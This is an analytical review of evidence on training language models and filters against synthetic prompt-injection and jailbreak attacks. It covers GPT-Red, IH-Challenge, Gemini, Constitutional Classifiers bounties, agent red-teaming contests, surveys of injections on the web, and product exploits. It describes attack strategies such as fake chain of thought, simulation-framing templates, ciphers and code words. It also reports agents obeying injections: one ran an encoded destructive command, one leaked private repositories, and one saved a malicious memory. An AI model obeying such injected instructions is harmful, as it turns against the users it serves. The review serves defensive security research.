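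The improvement on fake chain-of-thought attacks is very large, but GPT-Red uses these attacks itself, so the result mainly measures *a*, the failure rate on covered strategies in the earlier formula. The low ASR in the contest scenarios was also measured with GPT-Red, whose output trained the defender. GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's models only up to GPT-5.5, so it might do better after training against GPT-5.6.

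Only the last test in the table used human-written attacks, and it replayed existing ones. Wallace and colleagues don't give the number of attacks or say how many had worked on earlier GPT models. If the 13% success rate against GPT-5.1 refers to the same attacks, the older model already resisted 87% of them. A perfect score would also be very weak evidence of robustness if OpenAI replayed only the 95 published attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model.

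Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI also improved its models' general abilities and changed parts of their training other than the attacks. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's post. A copy of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks would be a much better comparison, but OpenAI hasn't reported results for one.

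OpenAI also didn't train a copy of the model on human-written attacks alone. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of attacks from people, prompted models and real incidents are too small, so models overfit to the patterns in them. This is plausible, but they don't test it. Their results therefore support using synthetic attacks but don't establish that synthetic attacks protect better than human-written ones.

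OpenAI also reports that the training didn't affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but its post gives no figures for this. If this is right, then unlike some of the small models in the earlier experiments, GPT-5.6 didn't become robust simply by doing less.

### People attack a model trained on synthetic attacks

An earlier OpenAI project did test its defender against people who could revise their attacks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions from the company that runs the model first, then those from the application's developer, then the user's, and text from tools last.

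The training tasks are deliberately simple. A high-priority message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN or require it to include the word "kiwi" in every reply, and a short program checks whether it complied. A frozen language model without safety training tries to make the model being trained (the defender) break the rule. The attacker queries the current version of the defender, revises its attack, and submits a final version to be used in training. Although the attacker itself is not trained, its attacks become harder because it is responding to a defender that keeps improving.

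To keep the model from learning shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password appears, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the instructions contain a password and a note that it isn't confidential, so a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on general safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

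The attackers in the live test were 127 remote workers in the United States, about half of whom had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. For each combination of model and type of task, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. This encouraged them to persist with the hardest tasks and to keep their methods to themselves. Some of them attacked a version of the trained model that had an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each reply for violations.

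| Defender | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training, with the monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People tried harder against the trained model but succeeded on only about a third as many tasks. The drop is much too large to be due to chance. This is the best evidence from a developer that training on synthetic attacks can protect a model from new attacks by people. The monitor's additional benefit is less certain because the comparison is based on only roughly 31 successes without it and 19 with it.

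The test has important limits as evidence about agents. The workers typed their attacks directly into the chat and faced the same types of task that the model had trained on, so only the attackers were new. Most of the workers probably had less experience than people who enter injection contests. As with GPT-5.6, no version of the model was trained only on human-written attacks.

The improvement varied widely across the recorded tests in the same study. On an internal set of machine-written injections against agents, resistance rose from 44% to 100%, which alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. On CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark that includes prompt injections, it rose from 88% to 91%. On TensorTrust's human attacks, it rose from 86% to 94% when the rule was in the highest-priority message and from 76% to 91% when it was in the developer's message. Failures on TensorTrust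 therefore fell by about 60%, close to the fall in the live test.

The training didn't lower the model's scores on science and mathematics questions, but it reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversations from 71% to 66%. It also reduced a score for how well the model's style suited users, from 46% to 40%.

Guo and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against the finished model. Its success rate started low and climbed steadily. The output monitor slowed the attacker's progress but didn't stop it. So the finished model still had weaknesses that a persistent attacker could learn to exploit. This is a reason to expect that another round of GPT-Red could also find weaknesses in GPT-5.6.

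In OpenAI's two projects, people made live attacks only on the model trained with a frozen attacker. The model trained with GPT-Red, a much stronger attacker, faced only recorded human attacks. Self-play beat frozen attackers in the controlled experiment, so a model trained with GPT-Red seems likely to do at least as well against the same workers as the first model did. But GPT-Red's extra training might instead teach it to exploit weaknesses that people would never find.

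### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini gives reason for caution about recorded attacks, including machine-written ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 on synthetic attacks that had worked on Gemini 2.0. In the paper's tests, the attacker mainly tries to make the agent leak private information from the user's conversation, such as a passport number.

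The developers used three automated searches to find the original attacks. TAP and Actor-Critic write attacks in ordinary language and revise them based on the target's responses. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps the ones that make the attack more likely to work. A language model then imitated the successful attacks to produce thousands more in different styles and scenarios.

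To get examples of correct behaviour, the researchers showed the model each attack with an added warning against exposing private information and kept the replies in which it ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 to imitate those replies without seeing the warning, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

For a replay test, the researchers collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

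They then ran the three searches afresh against Gemini 2.5. Each search was for a single injection that would work across many conversations. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best injection made the model leak a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
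|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average ASR reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, averaged across the six comparisons. Most of this reduction comes from Beam Search, which produces strings of random tokens unlike anything a person would write. For the two searches that use ordinary language, the average reduction is about 29 points. That smaller figure is probably the better guide to human attackers, though no person attacked Gemini 2.5 in these tests.

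Although TAP had helped generate the training data, it still succeeded almost every time on the calendar, where the tool was new and TAP could start a new search. The recorded attacks had exploited weaknesses in Gemini 2.0, many of which no longer existed in Gemini 2.5. A new search could look for the weaknesses that remained. Shi and colleagues say that without these further tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

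Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have made it more vulnerable, which Shi and colleagues suggest offset part of the benefit of adversarial training. As with GPT-5.6, nobody tested the new model without that training, so the training could have helped more than the table indicates.

Ending the prompt with a warning not to expose private information protected against TAP far better than training alone did. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5, so training helped a little on top of the warning. The warning isn't a complete solution, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

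OpenAI's December 2025 account of Atlas describes a similar cycle of attack and training in a product already in use. OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections, and the company trained the agent on the attacks that still worked. It then released the new model to all Atlas users, with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so the account is evidence that synthetic attacks shape a deployed agent, but it doesn't show how much they protect it. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

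### The newest system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now give more figures for prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that continues the GPT-Red approach on a larger scale. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injections, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and in 0.21% of attempts against Astra.

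Gray Swan, a security company, provides a more independent test. It selects attacks from its public injection contests and runs them against each model. People probably wrote most of these attacks, but the test only replays them. The published figures estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published results from a version of this test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that Anthropic's version had 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. OpenAI's had 1,810, so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

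| Model | ASR within 15 attempts, Anthropic's version | ASR within 15 attempts, OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Not reported |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Not reported |

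OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, and GPT-Red's success rate was much lower against GPT-5.6 than against GPT-5.5. The ASR for Gray Swan's attacks, however, fell only from 20.8% to 20.0%. GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded attack from the 2025 contest but failed in at least a fifth of cases when it faced newer attacks and 15 attempts.

One would expect this result if GPT-Red's additional attacks mostly repeated strategies that GPT-5.5 had already learned to resist, or added ones that people don't use. There are other possible explanations. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the comparison can't measure the total benefit of the approach. GPT-5.6 may also have been better at carrying out attackers' tasks, which would hide some improvement in resistance. Even so, the result is strong evidence against using GPT-Red's success rate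 to measure how well a model resists human attacks.

The two tests also rank the versions of GPT-5.6 differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates in OpenAI's indirect tests of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol was therefore the most vulnerable version in OpenAI's tests, but it was the most robust in Gray Swan's. The differences in OpenAI's results are small, but a company using them to choose the safest version would have picked Luna instead of Sol.

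Astra did much better than Sol on both tests. Its ASR on Gray Swan's attacks was 8.5%, less than a third of Sol's 27.0%. This suggests that OpenAI's newer training carries over to human attacks, at least recorded ones. It is unclear how much synthetic attacks contributed, because Astra is also more capable, its training changed in other ways, and Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled. The result would also be weaker evidence if Astra had trained on attacks from the same contests, which OpenAI neither confirms nor rules out.

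OpenAI tested transfer between automated attackers more directly for jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, and Astra refused a high share of these prompts overall. Astra also improved against attackers that could adapt over several turns and were, according to OpenAI, quite different from those used in training. These results make it less likely that Astra merely memorised one generator's patterns. But they concern harmful requests in chat, so they apply only partly to an agent that reads a malicious email.

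Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate in Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test, but this doesn't help compare synthetic with human training data, because a benchmark score doesn't show which attacks a company trained on. Anthropic also helped develop the benchmark, according to TechFeed, and may have understood its scenarios better than its competitors did.

The ASR depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. For Opus 5, it is 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. In a Gray Swan test of an older model, Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate with 100 attempts would have been about 99%. Attacks therefore probably failed nearly every time in some scenarios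 and succeeded quickly in others. An attacker who can choose the scenario would succeed more often than the average.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives the same three figures but attributes them to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack system. The 63% figure would be more worrying if the attacks were fixed than if a program kept revising them.

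Anthropic's most favourable result for Opus 5 concerns browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 test scenarios. This is encouraging, but each new scenario could still carry a small risk.

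## Tests with live human attackers

GPT-5.6 resisted every recorded attack from the 2025 contest, but those attacks were written to beat older models. Replaying them tests only the mix of strategies that worked on those models. In a live test, attackers can switch to the strategies that GPT-5.6 fails against most often, as a criminal would.

Methods also spread between people. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, nine contestants submitted nearly identical versions of one template, either because they had shared it or because they all knew the same trick.

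Recorded attacks can also fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A live attacker can try again after a failure, but a replay test that runs each attack once counts the model as robust to that attack.

A good result in a live test means only that the attackers didn't find a weakness in the time they had. The strength of this evidence depends on who they were, how much they were paid and how long they tried.

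### Filters trained on synthetic attacks

Anthropic has run a long series of live tests on classifiers trained largely on synthetic data. These are separate models that read a chat and block it if the user seeks dangerous help, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained the first ones and describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what the model may and may not help with. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, and explaining how to purify a restricted chemical is not.
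2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Other models and programs vary this text by translating it, paraphrasing it or rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks.
5. The developers add a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms. They then train one classifier to read the user's messages and another to read the model's replies.

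People's ideas still reached the training data through the descriptions of known techniques, but machines wrote the attacks.

Sharma and colleagues then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten of their forbidden questions. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports that participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

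This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks this much is bound to stop many attacks, so the result is weak evidence about any filter that people would be willing to use.

The researchers then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues also replayed some of the bounty hunters' prompts against improved classifiers, which did better than the prototype. They caution that the bounty hunters had not designed those prompts to beat the new system.

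In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A five-day test would have missed all four. Anthropic had also added cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted better attackers or persuaded participants to keep going.

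The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a dangerous chemical with a harmless word. Sharma and colleagues had already trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. The attackers therefore seem to have succeeded partly by finding versions of this strategy that the classifier missed. More varied training examples of the same strategies might have helped.

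### Four versions of the filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks on the original design. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a longer text and asked the model to reassemble them. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words. The output classifier read the reply without the question, so it sometimes couldn't tell what the code words meant.

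The researchers therefore switched to a single classifier that reads the question and the reply together. They used an existing kind of input classifier with no special training. Any improvement came from classifying the two texts together, and perhaps from using a larger model to read the replies, rather than from new attack data.

Later versions of the system use less compute because a small classifier screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check uses the protected model's internal activations, which adds almost no compute.

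People attacked all four designs for bounties, with the maximum ranging from $25,000 to $35,000. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
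|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, which refused very little ordinary traffic, and found only one high-risk vulnerability. The prototype's success in 2025 therefore didn't depend entirely on its very high refusal rate.

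The final version's lead over the others is less certain. If it had failed as often per attempt as the first design, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of exposing one or none. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the bounties during testing. The three newer designs combined had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. The first design's rate would predict about 19, a difference that is much less likely to be due to chance.

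The zero for the third design covers only the bounty programme. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for that design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The training data may not have been purely synthetic either. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers only on attacks from people whose conversations were not used in training, which implies that other people's conversations were. They recommend regular human red-teaming alongside synthetic tests, because relying on synthetic tests alone can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases.

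### Why a chat filter isn't an agent

These are among the most direct tests of whether training on synthetic attacks stops new attacks by people. Machines wrote most of the training attacks, and people with money at stake then spent thousands of hours looking for new ones. In the first bounty programme, no successful report used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without these filters. Synthetic data can evidently make a defence very hard for people to beat. Nobody trained a matching filter on human-written attacks alone, so the tests don't show whether synthetic or human-written attacks are better for training.

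But a filter has an easier job than an agent. It looks for a narrow range of dangerous subjects, which developers can describe in a list of rules. A prompt injection can be about anything, and an agent can't just block the conversation, because that would leave the user's task unfinished.

The attackers' goal was also unusually hard. They needed one method that worked on most or all of the questions, whereas a single wrong tool call can harm an agent's user. People beat the 2025 prototype many times by a looser standard, which required an answer with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. More than 30 reports met that standard on the easiest question, and four met it on the hardest.

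Disguising a request can also make the model's answer less accurate. Under two of the jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This is a problem for an attacker who needs reliable instructions for making a weapon, but an attacker who only wants an agent to forward an email can probably tolerate a much less capable model.

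### Twelve defences and two kinds of attacker

In the 2024 study *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, human attackers had an attack success rate of over 70% against chatbot defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attacks. The human attackers could use several turns, while the automated attacks were limited to one message, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from human ingenuity and how much from the extra turns.

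Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences more systematically, choosing for each one the attacks they thought most likely to work. Some used automated methods, including attackers trained by reinforcement learning and searches in which a language model repeatedly revised an injection. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their injections and try again, and they beat all 40 challenges.

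| Kind of defence | Defences | ASR of automated attacks | Successful human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or repeated instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | About 95% or more | 265 against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% | No separate figure |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, about 90% or more for the others | Hundreds in total |
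| Checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON | 69 against MELON |

These are the main figures for each defence, but attacks succeeded less often on some underlying models. With Spotlighting, for example, the search had an attack success rate of 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% against GPT-5 Mini.

The three trained defences are the most relevant here because they were trained on attacks generated by programs. The automated attacker often beat them by imitating the developer's instructions. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both models, so the results can be compared.

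| Model | ASR of a fixed attack | ASR of the search | Median attempts before the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Training seems to have removed most of the vulnerability to the fixed attack. Against the search, it made the attacker need about 23 more attempts, which is very little extra work for an automated attacker. The increase in effort is slightly larger than the doubling Ziegler and colleagues found when contractors attacked their classifier by hand.

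Meta SecAlign was trained on template-based injections in a setting without tool calls, so its failure is strong evidence against training on a fixed set of simple attacks, but not against all synthetic data. Nasr and colleagues argue, from experience with image recognition, that training works only when the attacker keeps adapting to the defender during training. GPT-Red adapts in this way, unlike the attacks used to train Meta SecAlign. Even with an adaptive attacker, Nasr and colleagues expect training to protect only against the kinds of attack that the attacker could produce.

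Contestants collectively succeeded on all 29 scenarios, and the search succeeded on 69% of them. Some of the scenarios used Meta SecAlign, so people successfully attacked that model too. But hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the search had one run of up to 800 attempts. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The human advantage therefore came partly from the number of people trying, and it may not last, since GPT-Red later did far better than people on a different set of contest scenarios.

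The search produced many disguises, such as fake system logs and encoded text, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them. If that is typical, automated attackers are better at adapting known strategies to a particular defender than at inventing new ones. Training on their attacks would then help agents resist known strategies but do little against those that only people have found.

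The contest also shows how misleading human attackers' success rates per attempt can be. In one scenario, 12.8% of attempts on a Gemini model succeeded without a filter and 32.5% succeeded with one. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or because they had learned what worked by the time they reached the filtered one, rather than because the filter helped them. To measure what a defence adds, researchers need to control who attacks which version and in what order.

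### What contestants found in agents

Two larger contests tested ordinary models as agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the Agent Red Teaming challenge in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30.

The indirect injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 had a similar overall attack success rate, 3.2%. Most of its scenarios also required attackers to conceal what had happened, so the similar rate doesn't mean that agents had failed to improve.

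In the main rounds of the second contest, contestants broke the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of the 37 scenarios and the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the contest closed, which suggests that contestants were not running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the experiment to see how well they transferred, meaning how often an attack written for one model also worked on another.

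| Model that the attacks had originally beaten | ASR on Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Not a transfer | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that beat robust models exploit general weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The best contestants may also have written most of the attacks that beat Opus, and people could adapt a method that had worked on one model to another, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

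In either case, a replay test built mainly from attacks on weak models will make a strong model look more robust than it is. Opus 4.5 failed on only 2.5% of the rerun attacks, most of which had originally succeeded against less robust models. The same problem probably affects training data. A generator trained only against a small open model may mostly produce attacks that a frontier model already resists.

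Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to label the strategies in every attempt and reduced the labels to 27. The most successful strategy was fake chain of thought, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the agent to switch off its critical thinking worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked in 4.0%.

These rates are only slightly above the overall average of 3.2%, so an attacker's choice of strategy is a poor predictor of whether the attack worked. How the attacker carried it out seems to matter more. Training on a few examples of each of the 27 strategies could therefore still leave an agent vulnerable. The best strategies also differed between the three settings, which were coding, using a computer screen and calling other tools. Only one strategy ranked in the top three in more than one setting.

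GPT-Red also uses fake chain of thought, which is encouraging for synthetic training. However, the organisers had switched off reasoning in most of the models, and the strategy may work differently on models that reason before acting.

The most widely effective template came from a single contestant, who told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's orders as part of the control panel. With minor changes to the template, this contestant succeeded 63 times, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Three other widely effective templates also came from one person each. A developer who collected attacks from a few hundred people could easily miss the person whose method matters most, and could not detect the gap from the average contestant's success rate.

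### Rankings without training data

Robustness in the second contest depended more on who made the model than on how capable it was. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its ASR was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for instance, had similar science scores but ASRs of 8.5% and 4.8%. Training methods are a likely explanation, but companies mostly don't disclose which attacks they train on.

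Meta SecAlign is a partial exception, because its developers have described how they trained it. Attackers in the contest had a higher ASR against it than against the Claude and GPT models. The contest did not include the Llama model it was built on, so the results can't show how much the training helped. The bounty test by Guo and colleagues was much smaller but is more informative on this point, because people attacked the same model before and after synthetic training.

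Contests also change the training data of later models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models to help it improve its defences. If a company's model does better in a later contest, the company may have trained it on these human-written attacks, on synthetic variations of them, or on both.

Gray Swan relaunched the contest in October 2026, but no results appear to be available yet. No one appears to have published a live test in which people try prompt injections on GPT-5.6 or a newer model, either.

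## Attacks recorded against deployed agents

Contestants work hard at breaking agents because each success can earn them money. Most people who plant prompt injections on the public web seem to make much less effort, and many aren't trying to harm anyone.

### Injections on the public web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of an October 2025 copy of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They reviewed the matches and discarded more than half, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two search engines for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312 injections.

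The researchers sorted the injections by aim, and some had more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Make it return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Forbid it to train on the page |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | Make it include a telltale word in a form |
| Replace the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | Give it an unrelated task |
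| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | Make it write only positive reviews |
| Steal data | 13 | Make it reveal its hidden instructions |

Site operators planted 78.4% of the injections on their own sites, often to keep out programs that copy their content. About 99% of the injections were crude instructions for the model to drop its current task, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

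These injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, each page in four formats. Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of runs, and closed models did so in 0.6%. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have done next.

*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search by Google, which used monthly copies of the web with two to three billion pages each. Google's researchers searched for common phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to deter AI agents, with a few attempts to steal data or delete files. They saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Google gives no total but says the malicious category grew by 32% between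 November 2025 and February 2026.

Security companies report more malicious activity. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) draws on data that its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, collects from the web. The most common aim was again irrelevant output, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of cases aimed to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation. One page with a scam advertisement repeated an injection 24 times in different disguises to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed AI ad reviewer.

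Unit 42 doesn't give the number of cases behind its percentages, and as a security company it probably sees more suspicious sites than a general survey would include. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes only ten cases, including attempts at financial fraud and theft of access keys. These are useful examples, but they can't show how common such attacks are.

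### What a browser agent encountered

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, because a page can be on the web for years without an agent reading it. A classifier and a list of text patterns flagged about 1.1 million suspicious pages. Three language models each voted twice on whether a page contained a real injection, and 58,036 pages received at least four yes votes out of six. After removing private information and checking quality, the researchers kept 32,187 injections with their original wording.

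BrowseSafe, an earlier benchmark of synthetic injections, had no categories for fake policy updates, fake verification requests or attempts to override the user's preferences, all of which were frequent on real sites. This is direct evidence that a synthetic collection can miss common real-world attack strategies, although a defender trained on similar attacks might still resist them.

When Chen and colleagues replayed the recorded injections against agents, the injections succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks. A program then revised the failed injections using feedback from the agent, and the average attack success rate reached 78.79%. The low success rate of field attacks therefore reflects the attackers' lack of effort at least as much as the agents' strength.

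Chen and colleagues also trained a small filter on their collection. On HTML web pages, it was more accurate overall than GPT-6 Astra and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, compared with 14.32% for GPT-6 Astra. Field attacks can evidently make good training data for a filter. But the test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter would detect new attack strategies.

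### Flaws in deployed products

Attacks demonstrated on particular products show much more skill. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) analyses six of them, and three are especially useful for judging what training on attacks could fix.

One attack targeted Claude's ability to operate a computer. The user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, which contained a destructive command. Claude refused to run the command when it was written in plain text, but decoded and ran an encoded version. This was mainly a failure of judgement, because Claude couldn't ignore a document the user had asked it to follow and had to recognise that one of the instructions was harmful. Training on disguised commands might well help.

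Another attack targeted agents connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The attacker posted a seemingly ordinary bug report on a public project. When a user asked the agent to deal with it, the report made the agent copy information from the user's private projects into the public one. Training might make an agent less likely to act on such reports, but it can't change the agent's permissions. An agent with no access to private projects while it works on a public one couldn't leak information from them.

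The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, began with a document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document correctly and asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer, yes or no, triggered the injection, which saved a malicious instruction in Copilot's memory and so affected later conversations. Training could make Copilot less likely to save such an instruction, but once it is in memory, the model may treat it as trusted guidance. Chang and colleagues therefore argue for separate controls on what an agent can write to memory and how it uses those memories later.

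A model with perfect judgement would have resisted all three attacks, and tighter controls could have limited the damage from a model with poor judgement. So when a company fixes a flaw by changing permissions, the fix is not evidence that the model has become more robust.

### How field attacks differ from training data

Developers rarely publish the attacks they train on, so the best available comparisons use public benchmarks. Chang and colleagues labelled nine of them, including two from contests with human attackers. Most of the benchmark attacks were visible to the user, easy to understand and complete in a single piece of text. They took effect without any special condition and did not change the agent's memory. The Copilot attack differs on two of these points, because it waited for the user's reply and changed the agent's memory. The nine benchmarks combined lacked 13% of the possible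 pairs of attack properties.

| Property | Attacks in the field | Comparison with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mostly disruption and protecting content | No measured comparison with training sets |
| Placement | 87% hidden in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, but 37.8% in plain view in Unit 42's data | Most benchmark attacks are visible |
| Length | The commonest templates are a sentence or two | No measured comparison |
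| Language | In 24.4% of the pairs of pages in BrowseSafe++, the injection shares no language with the page | No measured comparison with training sets |
| Number of steps | Mostly a single order, though an attack on Devin, a coding agent, used two web pages | Most benchmark attacks use one piece of text |

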